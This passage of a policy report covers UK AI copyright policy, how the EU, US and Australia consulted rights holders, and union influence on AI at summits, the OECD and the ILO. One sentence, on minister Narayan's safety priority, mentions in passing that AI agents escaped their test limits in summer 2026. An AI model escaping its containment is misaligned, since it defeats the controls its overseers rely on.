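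British law matters more for smaller firms that adapt an existing model to a particular job, such as legal research. They often do this work in Britain with specialised data and can't easily move it abroad. A strict licensing rule could bind a start-up in Leeds much more tightly than the American company whose model it builds on. That is a fair objection to option 1, although being bound by the rule might also make these start-ups some of the most promising customers for British licences.

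The government proposed to keep monitoring most other issues. It would not intervene in the licensing market, create a new regulator or require developers to disclose their training data. Instead, it would work with industry on best practice for disclosure, and this work might inform later legislation. Its most definite proposal was to remove copyright protection for works that a computer creates without a human author, a protection that hardly anyone seems to use.

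Ministers then promised to consult on digital replicas, meaning AI imitations of a person's voice or appearance, and to set up a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content. They also promised to review how creators can control their work online, including input transparency, and to form a working group on independent and smaller creative organisations.

The last of these addressed a complaint that the larger companies had less reason to make. The Creators' Rights Alliance had told the consultation that individual creators struggled to deal with big AI firms, even through representative bodies, and that the few existing licensing deals brought them little. If the government had adopted only the option that 81 per cent supported, a photographer might have had a firmer right to payment but no practical way to collect it.

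### The Lords committee's reply

The Lords committee's report, published on 6 March, argued that copyright law was not out of date. SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026) reports that the committee blamed widespread unlicensed use and a lack of transparency. The committee wanted a mandatory disclosure framework and protection against unauthorised replicas and harmful imitations of a creator's style. It also asked the government for a final decision within twelve months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and copyright*.

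The government replied on 15 May, according to Walker Morris' *Creative Industries under threat*. It mostly repeated its position from March and didn't accept mandatory transparency. Wiggin's *AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries* reports that Baroness Keeley, who chaired the committee, welcomed the retreat from the opt-out but said that "only a mandatory framework" would create a level playing field.

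Her argument is about competition between developers as well as fairness to creators. Under voluntary best practice, a company that publishes a full list of its sources is easier to sue than a rival that publishes nothing. A legal duty to disclose sources would remove at least that disadvantage, provided it also covered models trained abroad and sold in Britain.

### New ministers and old promises

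In July 2026 Andy Burnham became prime minister and disbanded the technology department, which had led the work on AI and copyright. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reports that peers immediately put an urgent question to the government about the consequences for AI and science. The department's responsibilities were split between the culture department, now called Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. This split could be awkward, as when both secretaries of state had to sign the answer to a committee's questions about research funding (Nandy and Reynolds, 2026).

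Narayan became Britain's first AI minister to attend Cabinet. World IP Review, which had regretted the absence of intellectual property from the Bletchley objectives, made the same complaint about his appointment in *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK's first Cabinet-level AI Minister*. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a House of Commons committee's letter to Narayan, lists his posts in both the Cabinet Office and the new business department. In a letter on AI regulation that September, Narayan (2026) described the government's overriding priority as "the safety and security of the British people". This was reasonable after a summer in which AI agents had escaped their test limits, but it suggested that he would again leave copyright to others in government.

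It was not obvious who in government was responsible for the creative industries' concerns about AI. *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI* (Keeley, 2026) appealed directly to the new prime minister. Phelan's petition on Parliament's website, *Protect creators' rights*, asked for a legal duty on developers to disclose the copyrighted works they trained on. It collected more than 10,000 signatures, enough to require a government response. The business department answered on 27 August, which suggests that it had the lead. It said officials were still considering what information would help creators and what developers could reasonably provide, and that the outcome might include the duty the petition proposed. The working group for smaller organisations was still being set up.

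On 13 October Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to Ian Murray, the culture department's minister for creative industries. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she first asked which minister and department were responsible for AI and copyright. Three years after Scully had sent creators to a separate channel, the committee that scrutinises the creative industries could not tell who was running that channel. Dinenage then went through the promises made in March and asked for answers by 30 October.

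| Promise of March 2026 | Due | Position by mid-October |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation on digital replicas | Summer 2026 | Not launched |
| Interim report from a labelling taskforce | Autumn 2026 | Committee still asking about progress in setting up the taskforce |
| Review of creator control and input transparency | No date | Officials still working on it in August; not published |
| Working group on independent creators | No date | Government still setting it up in August |

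There is no sign that Murray had replied publicly by early December, though he may have replied privately. There is also no sign that the government had launched the consultation on replicas or published the review. The labelling report was due in the autumn, so it was at best very late.

A separate project, the Creative Content Exchange, started on time. It is meant to become a marketplace where AI developers and others can license digitised cultural works. The government announced a pilot in January 2026, with public institutions as the first participants. The Exchange might eventually help a photographer find customers, but it was designed around museums and archives with large collections.

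### The arguments about delay

The government argues for waiting partly because more evidence will soon be available from other countries. By its count, claimants had started more than 70 copyright cases about AI in American courts, most of them involving fair use. The EU was reviewing its new transparency rules, and the market for licences was growing. If Parliament created a copyright exception now and American judges later decided that developers had to pay, Britain would have given developers free use of work they were paying for elsewhere. Rights holders should find this argument fairly attractive, and some do. ALPSP (2026), an association of scholarly publishers, fully supported the government's commitment to "proportionate, evidence-based" reform.

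Others say that waiting is harmful. The Lords committee argued that continued uncertainty was holding back the licensing market, and the technology industry made a similar argument for the opposite purpose. A commentary carried by Wired-GOV, which republishes public-policy news, argues that clearer rules on data mining would help Britain attract investment in AI. Both sides want certainty, but they want different rules, so a quick decision would have badly disappointed one of them.

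Whether delay hurts creators therefore depends on the subject. Delay on the exception keeps in place a law that most of them prefer to the alternatives on offer. Until the government decides, developers working in Britain still need permission. The government could revive the opt-out, which is a real worry for a publisher negotiating a long contract, but for now the delay protects the position that nine in ten respondents chose.

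Existing law gives rights holders much less protection on replicas and transparency. British law has no general right over one's own voice or face, and Equity, the actors' union, has petitioned Nandy to create one (Megaphone UK, *Protect Performers*). Waiting does nothing for an actor whose voice a company has cloned. The American fair-use cases are also a poor reason to wait, since they mostly concern copying works for training and will not settle who should control an actor's voice in Britain. A better reason is that there is no agreement on what a new right should cover, and a careless law could catch parody or an honest impressionist. The government would normally work that out through a consultation, but it failed to launch this one in the summer.

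Transparency is a harder question. The government has some reason to wait, since it can learn from the EU's experience and a badly designed duty could burden small firms without telling rights holders anything useful. But it also said in March that limited public information about licensing deals made their effects difficult to judge, and that it had too little evidence on how copyright affects AI. It is waiting for evidence that it could partly obtain by requiring developers, who hold much of the missing information, to disclose their sources. Disclosure would not reveal the price of any deal, but it would show which works developers use, and rights holders could compare those with the licences they have sold.

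## How have the EU, the United States and Australia consulted rights holders?

The European Union involved rights holders in drafting detailed rules, US senators consulted them before anyone had written a bill, and Australia set up a standing group to advise on copyright and AI. In all three cases, rights holders took part in the same process as large AI developers. The British government, by contrast, asked rights holders to comment on a policy it had already chosen.

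### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The preamble to the Act says that the copyright duty should apply wherever the training takes place, which is the problem that remains unsolved in British law. The Act only outlines these duties. The details are in a code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply.

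The European Commission opened the drafting of its code of practice for general-purpose AI to anyone with a relevant interest, including developers, academics, campaign groups and rights holders' organisations. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the first plenary on 30 September 2024, then split into four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three with the risks of the most powerful models, such as misuse and loss of control. The code therefore covered both the risks discussed at Bletchley Park and copyright, which Paul Scully had sent elsewhere, with different experts working on each.

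Independent academics chaired the groups and wrote the text. Two law professors, Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard, led the work on copyright. The chairs published each draft, took comments from participants in writing and at meetings, and then wrote the next one. The first draft came out on 14 November 2024, the second on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. The final code followed on 10 July, about two months late and three weeks before the duties took effect.

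The chairs held separate workshops for the companies that build the models, which would have to follow the code. Two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that these companies had privileged access, while most other participants had little chance to speak in the large online meetings. The chairs had a practical reason to meet the developers separately, since a voluntary code is useless if nobody signs it. But because developers could refuse to sign, they also had a bargaining advantage over groups such as songwriters' associations, which had nothing similar to withhold.

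The drafts are public, so readers can trace what happened to particular requests. The first draft would have required developers to make reasonable copyright checks before buying a dataset from another company. The third draft required only reasonable efforts to obtain information about such data, and the final code drops the commitment. The rule on pirate sites also became narrower. The first draft pointed developers to the Commission's watch list of piracy sites, whereas the final code covers sites that courts or public authorities in Europe have found to infringe copyright persistently and on a commercial scale.

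The final copyright chapter has five measures. A developer that signs it agrees to:

- adopt a copyright policy and keep it up to date (publishing a summary is only encouraged)
- avoid bypassing paywalls and similar protection when crawling the web, and exclude the pirate sites described above
- find and respect machine-readable reservations of rights, including those in robots.txt, a file in which a website tells crawlers what they may visit
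- take proportionate steps to stop its models from reproducing protected works in their output
- name a contact for rights holders and accept their complaints

None of this requires a developer to get a licence before training. The drafters could hardly have added such a rule, because a 2019 EU directive already allowed text and data mining unless rights holders opted out. They were writing guidance on how developers should respect opt-outs, but many rights holders objected to the opt-out system itself.

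About 40 organisations from the creative industries issued a joint statement on 30 July 2025 rejecting the code, the Commission's guidelines and the template for the training summary. They complained that the Commission had largely ignored the people the copyright duties were supposed to protect, and did not accept that the outcome was a balanced compromise.

The songwriter with forty songs shows why they were dissatisfied. Her lyrics appear on a fan website whose owner has never thought about robots.txt, so the developer can follow the code conscientiously, find no reservation and copy the lyrics. The code does allow for other kinds of reservation, such as metadata attached to a file, but only if they are recognised standards or already widely used. She can also complain to the developer's contact if she finds out that it copied her lyrics. She is unlikely to find out from the summary, since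 the template requires larger developers to list only the top 10 per cent of the web domains they crawled, measured by the amount of content taken. That list would probably include a big newspaper but not a fan site.

Some technology companies objected that the code was too demanding. Meta refused to sign, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. Google signed but warned about departures from existing copyright law and the exposure of trade secrets. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the copyright provisions an overreach. A weakness of covering both subjects in separate chapters of one code is that a company can accept the safety commitments without the copyright ones, as xAI did. xAI still had to comply with the Act's copyright duties in some other way, whereas a summit could not have imposed such duties on it.

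In December 2025 the Commission began a consultation on which machine-readable opt-outs developers should have to recognise, which could eventually help with the fan-site problem. In November it had promised an AI strategy for the cultural and creative sectors, to be prepared in 2026, as part of a cultural policy plan called the *Culture Compass for Europe*. Work on the strategy gives creators a new place to raise subjects that the code leaves out, such as jobs and training, but the strategy can't change the 2019 directive.

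### The Senate's AI Insight Forums

The US Senate started much earlier in the process. In the autumn of 2023, its majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and three colleagues from both parties held nine closed meetings, called AI Insight Forums, to educate senators before Congress wrote any laws on AI. More than 150 guests attended in all.

The first forum, on 13 September 2023, included both technology companies and unions, as the British unions wanted for Bletchley Park. The guests included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk, and Liz Shuler of the union federation AFL-CIO. Charles Rivkin of the Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, and Meredith Stiehm, the president of the Writers Guild of America West, also attended. Stiehm's members were on strike against the studios at the time, partly over AI, so the senators had both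 sides of that dispute in the room.

The seventh forum, held in Washington on 29 November, covered transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright. The guests included Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Dennis Kooker of Sony Music, the musician Rick Beato and Ben Brooks of Stability AI. Stability AI had also attended the Bletchley Park summit four weeks earlier, where no rights holders' association was present.

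The senators had given rights holders early, high-level access, but no draft to change. On 15 May 2024 Schumer's group published a roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, which called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI outside defence. On copyright, it mainly encouraged Senate committees to review forthcoming reports from the Copyright Office and the patent office and act as they saw fit. It also asked them to consider legislation against unauthorised imitations of a person's name, image, likeness or voice.

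Members of Congress introduced bills on these subjects. The NO FAKES Act would give people a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. The TRAIN Act would let copyright owners use a subpoena to find out whether a developer had trained on their works. A third bill, from Adam Schiff, would have required developers to tell the Copyright Office which copyrighted works were in their training data. None passed before that Congress ended in January 2025, but sponsors reintroduced the first two later that year.

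It's hard to credit even the bills to the forums. Senators had published a discussion draft of the NO FAKES Act in October 2023, before the copyright forum, and actors and record labels were already lobbying for it. The forum may have persuaded a few more senators that the problem was serious. But the senators who ran it could not promise their guests that any committee would take up a bill, let alone that both houses would pass it.

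### The Copyright Office's inquiry

The Copyright Office, which advises Congress on copyright law, asked much more detailed questions and let anyone answer them. It held public listening sessions in the spring of 2023 and opened a formal inquiry on 30 August. More than 10,000 comments arrived by December, nearly as many as the British consultation received a year later. The Office then published its findings in three parts.

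| Part | Date | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Digital replicas | July 2024 | Congress should create a federal right against unauthorised replicas |
| Copyrightability | January 2025 | Existing law is adequate; copyright protects human authorship, and prompts alone are generally not enough |
| Generative AI training | May 2025, pre-publication version | Some training is fair use and some is not; the licensing market should continue to develop without government intervention |

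The third part gave rights holders some of what they wanted, and it described songwriters' problem much as they might themselves, which few other official bodies had done. The Office concluded that a developer goes beyond the established limits of fair use if it uses vast numbers of works commercially to make content that competes with them, especially if it got the works illegally. The Office also took seriously the argument that large numbers of AI-generated songs could harm the market for human songs, even if no output copied a particular one.

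The report came out on 9 May 2025. The next day the White House dismissed the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter. Democrats in Congress linked her dismissal to the report. The timing does not prove a link, because the administration had also dismissed her superior, the Librarian of Congress, two days before it dismissed her. Perlmutter sued, and an appeals court allowed her to return to work in September while the case continued.

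The US Copyright Office can advise Congress and judges but can't decide what fair use covers. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for AI developers on fair use, each on the facts of the case before him. One of them, William Alsup, also found that fair use didn't protect Anthropic for building a library of pirated books. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, about $3,000 for each book covered. The settlement brought authors far more money than any consultation had, but it concerned how the company had acquired the books rather than its training on them.

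In recommendations to Congress in March 2026, the White House said it believed that training AI on copyrighted material does not break copyright law. It acknowledged that others disagreed and advised Congress to leave the question to the courts. It suggested that Congress could let rights holders negotiate collectively with AI companies without breaking competition law, provided the legislation didn't say when a licence was required. It also supported a federal law on digital replicas, similar to what the Copyright Office had recommended in 2024. Performers were still waiting for Congress to act on that recommendation.

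### Australia's reference group

Of the three, Australia comes closest to giving rights holders a permanent seat. In 2023, then attorney-general Mark Dreyfus held four ministerial roundtables on copyright with more than 50 organisations, according to the Attorney-General's Department (2023). On 5 December, the day after the last roundtable, he announced a Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Reference Group (CAIRG).

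The roundtables led to legislation on less contentious subjects. According to IP Australia's *Key copyright policy priorities*, a copyright bill that passed on 31 March 2026 came out of them. The bill set up a scheme for orphan works, whose owners nobody can find, and applied the same copyright rules to online and classroom lessons.

CAIRG started with 61 members, according to the Copyright Agency's *Copyright and AI Reference Group (CAIRG) update* (2024). The Attorney-General's Department's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Reference Group (CAIRG)* now lists more than 80 organisations and individuals that have taken part or expressed interest. They include Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as publishers, broadcasters, collecting societies, libraries, voice actors and the Media, Entertainment & Arts Alliance (MEAA), a trade union. The list also includes experts in Indigenous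 cultural and intellectual property, a subject that hardly came up at the summits.

A steering committee of 20 tests ideas before officials take them to the full group. Rights holders are well placed on it:

| Background | Members of the steering committee |
|---|---|
| Rights holders, and bodies that advise or support them | 10 |
| Technology and general business associations | 3 |
| Libraries and schools | 3 |
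| Academics, lawyers and consultants | 4 |

No AI developer has its own seat on the committee, and neither does MEAA. The head of APRA AMCOS, the collecting society for Australian songwriters, does have a seat, so songwriters are represented when officials first try out their ideas. India's copyright committee, by contrast, had no places for rights holders.

The Attorney-General's Department's *Copyright and AI Reference Group*, which sets out the group's rules, gives CAIRG "no decision-making authority or executive functions". The group's purpose is to inform the department's advice to ministers. Members may not reveal who said what, and the department publishes views without attributing them. The government decides how long the group continues. The department holds meetings online so that members don't have to pay for travel, but it can't pay them to attend, which is harder on freelance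 illustrators than on large companies such as Google.

For its first two years the group mostly exchanged information. It met in February 2024, and in May Google and the design company Canva explained to members how developers build and use AI models. Members then answered a questionnaire on the use of copyright works for training and, that September, responded to a paper on transparency. Officials presented the findings at later meetings. The work was slow, but it gave the government a detailed record of members' views by the time a definite proposal arrived from outside.

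That proposal came from the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, which put forward a text and data mining exception in a 2025 interim report, according to the National Law Review's *Copyright Act in Australia Won’t Permit Free use of Copyright Works* (2025). On 26 October the new attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled it out. She said the decision provided "certainty to Australian creators" in her office's announcement, *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*. The next day she read out creators' reactions in parliament. Annabelle Herd, who runs the record labels' association and sits on CAIRG's steering committee, called the decision "a win for creativity and Australian culture", according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Questions without notice* (2025).

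Australian rights holders won a clearer commitment than those in Britain, where the government said five months later only that it no longer preferred an exception. CAIRG may have contributed to the Australian commitment, but musicians had also campaigned in public and appeared before a Senate committee in the month it was made. Because CAIRG members' advice is confidential, the group's influence can't be separated from that of the musicians.

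Rowland left open the possibility of changing the law and asked CAIRG to consider three subjects: licensing, the copyright status of AI-generated material, and a cheaper way to bring small claims. The licensing options were voluntary deals or a new paid collective scheme in the Copyright Act. A collective scheme can involve payment without individual permission, so the government had ruled out free use but had not clearly ruled out use without consent, a distinction that became important in 2026.

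### The leaked opt-out plan

By mid-2026, copyright had become part of a negotiation over investment. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia AI copyright fight*, reported that AI companies including Anthropic were offering billions of dollars in data centres in return for a copyright exemption, and that the governing Labor Party was divided. According to the law firm Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI*, however, Anthropic had not asked for an exemption but wanted certainty on copyright as a condition of investing, and said it had no efficient way to find and license work from the many smaller rights holders.

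On 15 July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised creators almost everything they had asked for. In his speech, *AI in Australia's interests*, he said that no company should train on Australian books, music, art or news without the artist's control, including control over price. "Anything less, is theft," he added. He also used the speech to set up an Office of AI in his own department to coordinate policy, while the attorney-general continued to consult on copyright. Rights holders' standing group was in the attorney-general's department, so their best access was no longer to the people coordinating the policy.

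Two months later, on 15 September, the independent senator David Pocock tabled screenshots of a confidential government consultation titled "AI on Australian Terms". Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes its two options. Under the first, an AI company that had signed deals with enough rights holders could train on any other Australian material that its owners had not protected. Under the second, the company would sign deals with collecting societies and similar organisations, and those deals would also cover non-members' work in the same industry. Under both options, creators who wanted to keep their work out of training would have to "digitally protect" it.

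If the first option required twenty deals (an invented number), a developer could sign with twenty large labels, publishers and newspapers, then copy the songwriter's lyrics from the unprotected fan site, apparently without paying her. The screenshots may not show the whole scheme, though. Under the second option, a music society would license her songs whether or not she had joined it, so she might at least receive a share. She would not control the price under either option, which is difficult to reconcile with the prime minister's speech.

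The shadow attorney-general, Michaelia Cash, called the plan "a text and data mining exception with an opt-out bolted on". This fairly describes the first option as reported, but is less fair to the second, which involves a collective licence. The government replied that it was still consulting and wanted creators to have both control and compensation.

It is unclear whether CAIRG's members had seen the two options before the leak. The published record of the group's meetings ends in October 2025, when officials said they would send members a consultation paper on licensing. AI companies also had other ways to reach ministers. MEAA criticised the government for meeting senior executives from OpenAI and Anthropic days after the leak, according to VicNews' *Opt in to opt out?* (2026). Anthropic is not on CAIRG's published list, but that doesn't seem to have limited its access to the government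 much. OpenAI's head of global policy, Ann O'Leary, reportedly said that the company was not ready to discuss training in Australia while the copyright barriers remained.

Rights holders abroad then joined the campaign. On 19 October more than 60 signatories, only a few of them Australian, sent Albanese a letter published by the News/Media Alliance (2026). They feared that Australia would become a place to "launder infringement worldwide", since a developer could train a model there and sell it anywhere. Three days later, all 23 members of the Creators' Rights Alliance, a British coalition, signed their own letter against the opt-out (*Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government*, 2026). They had a practical interest because an Australian opt-out could have applied to their own members' work online.

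The signatories of the October letter also argued that the plan would clearly violate international treaties. The treaties allow exceptions to copyright only in special cases that don't conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably prejudice its owner. An opt-out for all commercial training could well fail that test, but "clearly" is too strong, because the EU is bound by most of the same treaties and has had an opt-out since 2019. The signatories' better evidence from Europe was their members' experience that opt-outs don't work.

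A serious argument for the plan is that a developer can negotiate with APRA AMCOS but not with everyone who has posted a poem or a photograph. If the law requires it to, it will train in another country, and those people will get neither a payment nor a choice. The industry minister, Tim Ayres, called the existing position "a stalemate if there's not leadership from government". Dean Ormston of APRA AMCOS answered for the music industry: "Tell us what you need and we'll negotiate a price." He could offer that because his society represents a large share of the music a developer would want, but nobody could make the same offer for amateur photographs.

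Rod Sims, a former head of Australia's competition regulator, rejected both the options and the argument for them. He had led the work on the code that pushed Google and Meta into paying Australian news companies. In a speech reported in Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026), he said that supermarkets deal with far more suppliers than AI companies seem willing to. Unlike a supermarket, however, an AI developer often can't identify its suppliers, such as the owner of an old web page.

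Sims also said that copyright law appeared to have the same effect on AI training in Australia as in the United States. That is doubtful, because Australia has no broad fair use exception like the one American developers had already used to win cases. The government may worry more about his constitutional point. The Australian constitution requires "just terms" when the Commonwealth acquires property, and overseas rights holders might argue that a small payment from a fund doesn't meet that standard.

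In November the Australian government was still considering two options, though they were described differently than before. Australasian Lawyer reports that one would require companies to pay into a central fund for creators, and the other would require them to make a minimum number of deals before they could use unprotected material. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026) wrote to Albanese on 2 November that it understood statutory licensing was also under consideration, and noted that the government had released no legislative text. Hamilton Locke expects draft legislation in early 2027. Until then, rights holders are responding to screenshots and summaries of the proposals, and existing law still requires a licence in most circumstances.

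### Did early access to drafting change the outcome?

| | EU code of practice | US forums and inquiry | Australian reference group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Nearly 1,000 at the first plenary, including developers and rights holders | More than 150 guests at the forums; more than 10,000 comments to the Copyright Office | More than 80 on the published list; 20 on the steering committee |
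| When rights holders entered | After the AI Act, before the first draft of the code | Before any comprehensive bill | Before the government had a policy on AI training |
| Influence on the text | Comments on three public drafts; several copyright commitments became weaker | No shared draft; a roadmap that referred copyright to committees | Confidential advice; no public evidence that members shaped the leaked options |
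| Result | A voluntary copyright chapter, backed by duties in the AI Act | Recommendations and bills, with fair use left to the courts | Exception ruled out in 2025; opt-out under consideration in 2026 |

Only the EU involved rights holders early in drafting a text that was later adopted, and the last draft was less favourable to them than the first. Their early involvement may have prevented an even weaker chapter, since developers pushed against their demands throughout. It didn't get them a licensing requirement, because the EU had settled that question in 2019.

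The American and Australian cases suggest that being consulted early gives rights holders little influence if someone else later writes the policy. Stiehm and Rivkin met the heads of the AI companies before Congress had a plan, but Congress still didn't pass a copyright law on training. Australian rights holders had been advising officials for more than two years when a senator's screenshots revealed a plan that many of them opposed. They had obtained a minister's public promise in 2025, however, and could at least hold the government to it.

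The laws in these three cases differ too much to isolate the effect of access, but the cases give a reason to doubt that taking part in drafting is enough by itself. European rights holders took part in drafting the code and ended up with a complaints contact and a rule on pirate sites. The code's strongest support came from the AI Act, in which elected legislators had already made copyright compliance a legal duty.

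## Through what channels are trade unions heard on AI?

Most of the workers whom trade unions represent own no rights in what they produce, so copyright law can do little for them. Suppose a call centre installs software that scores its agents' calls and suspends an agent when her score drops. No developer has copied anything of hers. She wants to know how the software calculated the score, and she wants a person to reconsider the suspension. She also would have wanted a say, through her union, before her employer installed the software.

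The European Trade Union Confederation asked for roughly this in March 2025, in *Artificial Intelligence for Workers, Not Just for Profit*. It wanted employers to involve unions in decisions about AI at work, workers to be able to contest automated decisions, and monitoring systems not to process psychological data or personal data unrelated to the job. The agent needs something from her employer, which may never have trained a model, whereas copyright owners mainly need something from AI developers. Unions can therefore use channels that publishers lack, including collective bargaining, in which they negotiate pay and conditions for a whole group of workers, and a UN agency where they have votes.

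Unions for writers and performers make both claims. A British novelist normally owns the copyright in her novel, but an American screenwriter usually doesn't own her script, because studios commission scripts as "works made for hire" and the law then treats the studio as the author. If the studio licenses that script to an AI developer, the fee belongs to the studio under copyright law, and the writer gets only what her contract or her union's agreement provides.

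### Inside and outside the Paris summit

Some of the union federations that joined the 2023 protest over the exclusion of workers from the Bletchley Park summit took part in the Paris summit in 2025. Christy Hoffman, general secretary of the service-sector federation UNI Global Union, spoke there on 10 February on a panel about the future of work. According to UNI Global Union's *UNI GS to AI Action Summit* (2025), the other speakers were the heads of Airbus, the staffing company Adecco and the International Labour Organization (ILO). Sonia Kgomo, a former Facebook content moderator, represented a project that organises African workers in the AI data supply chain. Eric Manzi of the International Trade Union Confederation also spoke at the summit, according to the confederation.

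Hoffman, a union leader, sat on a panel with a large employer, probably as part of the main sessions. But UNI called Hoffman "one of the few" participants speaking directly for workers, at an event with more than 1,000 people.

Other unionists tried to influence the summit from outside. The European confederation sent President Macron an open letter the same day, urging him and the EU institutions to confront big technology companies' dominance of AI (Davies, 2025). The EESC, an EU advisory body that includes unions and employers, held a side event with its French counterpart. VOA's *On sidelines of AI Summit in Paris, unions denounce its harmful effects* (2025) covers the counter-summit, which an alliance of artists' unions also supported.

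Manzi's confederation demanded that unions take part in decisions about introducing AI, and that people rather than algorithms have the final say on jobs and pay. It also wanted a binding ILO convention on work arranged through digital platforms, such as food delivery and online data labelling.

The declaration gave unions more than it gave copyright owners. Employment was one of the six priorities, with a network of observatories to follow, while intellectual property was one item on a list for reflection. The text that the Council of the European Union circulated before the summit also mentions "social dialogue", the usual term for talks between unions, employers and governments, but lists it last among the things AI should foster, after productivity and skills. Governments did not promise to consult unions, and the text does not mention collective bargaining.

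Unions got firmer language from employers. More than 70 employers signed a Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work, with commitments on collective bargaining, union consultation, training and labour standards in the AI supply chain, according to UNI Global Union's *Trustworthy AI pledge shows employer support for collective bargaining* (2025). Only rights holders had signed the creative sector's charter that week, whereas this pledge's signatories were employers, the kind of organisation whose behaviour unions wanted to change. The pledge was voluntary, however, and the employers willing to sign it were probably the least likely to fight a union over AI. Hoffman welcomed it but said it was "not a replacement for regulation".

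### Jobs without unions in New Delhi

The New Delhi summit also had sessions on employment. On the opening day, speakers argued that AI could improve job matching and training rather than replace workers, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026 Kicks Off* (2026). NeGD's *Labour Market Resilience in Focus* (2026) reports that participants in a session on the second day discussed early signs of pressure on younger workers in jobs more exposed to AI.

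Evidence of union participation is much harder to find for the New Delhi summit than for the Paris one. The main international federations do not appear to have published any account of taking part. Some union members may well have attended the event, given its size, but a federation that had spoken on a main stage would normally have told its members. ILO's *AI and the World of Work* does announce a later webinar on developments at the summit, with a speaker from the International Trade Union Confederation.

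The declaration, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), covers work under the heading "Human Capital". Governments encouraged cooperation on skills and took note of voluntary principles for reskilling and a playbook on workforce development. The text does not mention unions, working conditions, job losses or social dialogue, which the Paris statement had at least mentioned. Training is useful, but it does not give a camera assistant any say in whether a studio uses AI to replace her.

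Indian unions met in the same city a month later and complained of the "systematic exclusion of workers from decision-making", according to IndustriALL's *Indian unions unite around organizing and Just Transition* (2026). They were referring to Indian industry in general, not the summit. In July, unionists from the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, India and China, discussed AI at their own forum in Hyderabad, according to The Tribune's *BRICS trade union delegates call for worker-centric AI policies, stronger social dialogue*.

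### Advice at the OECD, votes at the ILO

Unions have a permanent place at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies that produces economic research and policy standards. Its Trade Union Advisory Committee, made up of national union federations, has formal consultative status, as does a similar committee for business. The union committee can comment on drafts and send people to expert groups, but only governments adopt the results.

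One of the committee's advisers was a member of the expert group that helped prepare the OECD's 2019 AI principles. The principles call on governments to ensure a fair transition for workers, "including through social dialogue". A union adviser would want this wording, but governments used to dealing with unions might have chosen it anyway. Unlike a summit guest, the committee doesn't need a new invitation each time, so it can raise the subject again when the OECD revises its standards.

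Unions can vote at the ILO, the UN agency for work. Each of the 187 member countries may send two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate to the annual conference, and all four vote individually. A convention, a treaty that binds the countries that ratify it, needs two-thirds of the votes cast. With full attendance, workers' delegates hold a quarter of the votes, and a text that they all supported and every employers' delegate opposed would need five-sixths of the government votes to pass.

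On 12 June 2026 the conference adopted Convention 193 on platform work by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). Employers' representatives had argued for more flexible rules during the negotiations, but at most eight of them voted against the final text. Manzi's confederation had asked for this convention in Paris sixteen months earlier, when it was already on the ILO's agenda. Unions therefore obtained a binding text on one of their summit demands, but it came from the ILO, through a process that began in 2023.

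The convention covers much of what the call-centre agent wanted. Platforms must tell workers which automated systems monitor or evaluate them. Workers can ask for a written explanation of a decision such as non-payment or suspension, and for a review with human involvement. These rules protect people who label data for AI developers, and probably also an illustrator who finds commissions through a freelancing platform. They don't help the agent, because she works for an ordinary company. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights* notes that workers under similar automated control may have different safeguards depending on whether they work for a platform or a conventional employer.

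The convention also binds only countries that ratify it, and delegates ran out of time to finish the non-binding recommendation on how to apply it. The United States voted against the convention and Britain abstained. In 2023 the British government had argued that other forums were better suited than its summit to deal with mass automation. Britain may have abstained for reasons that had little to do with AI, since the convention also covers employment status and social security, but the abstention gave British unions little reason to expect quick ratification.

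Unions can also start a discussion at the ILO. IndustriALL's *ILO puts decent work at the centre of AI in manufacturing* (2026) describes a meeting that the federation, which represents industrial workers, initiated. There, in April 2026, governments, employers and unions agreed that workers must be informed and consulted in good time when a factory introduces AI likely to affect them. These conclusions are not a treaty, and IndustriALL had an interest in describing them favourably, but they are more specific about consultation than any summit declaration. The ILO's governing body was due to consider them in November.

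The ILO's director-general, Gilbert Houngbo, presented a report on AI and decent work to the International Labour Conference in June, according to the ILO's *International Labour Conference ends with adoption of the first Convention* (2026). The conference has not yet adopted a general convention on AI at work.

### The TUC's draft law

In April 2024 the Trades Union Congress (TUC) published a complete draft law, the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill. The TUC's lawyers wrote the bill with help from an advisory committee that included several unions, a professional body for personnel managers and techUK, the technology trade body that had attended the Bletchley Park summit. Committee members did not necessarily endorse every clause.

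Under the bill, an employer would have to assess the risks of an AI system and consult workers or their union before using it for "high-risk" decisions, such as hiring, dismissal and discipline. Workers could ask for an explanation of a decision and for a person to reconsider it. The bill would also ban the use of emotion recognition to a worker's disadvantage and make it easier to challenge discrimination by an algorithm.

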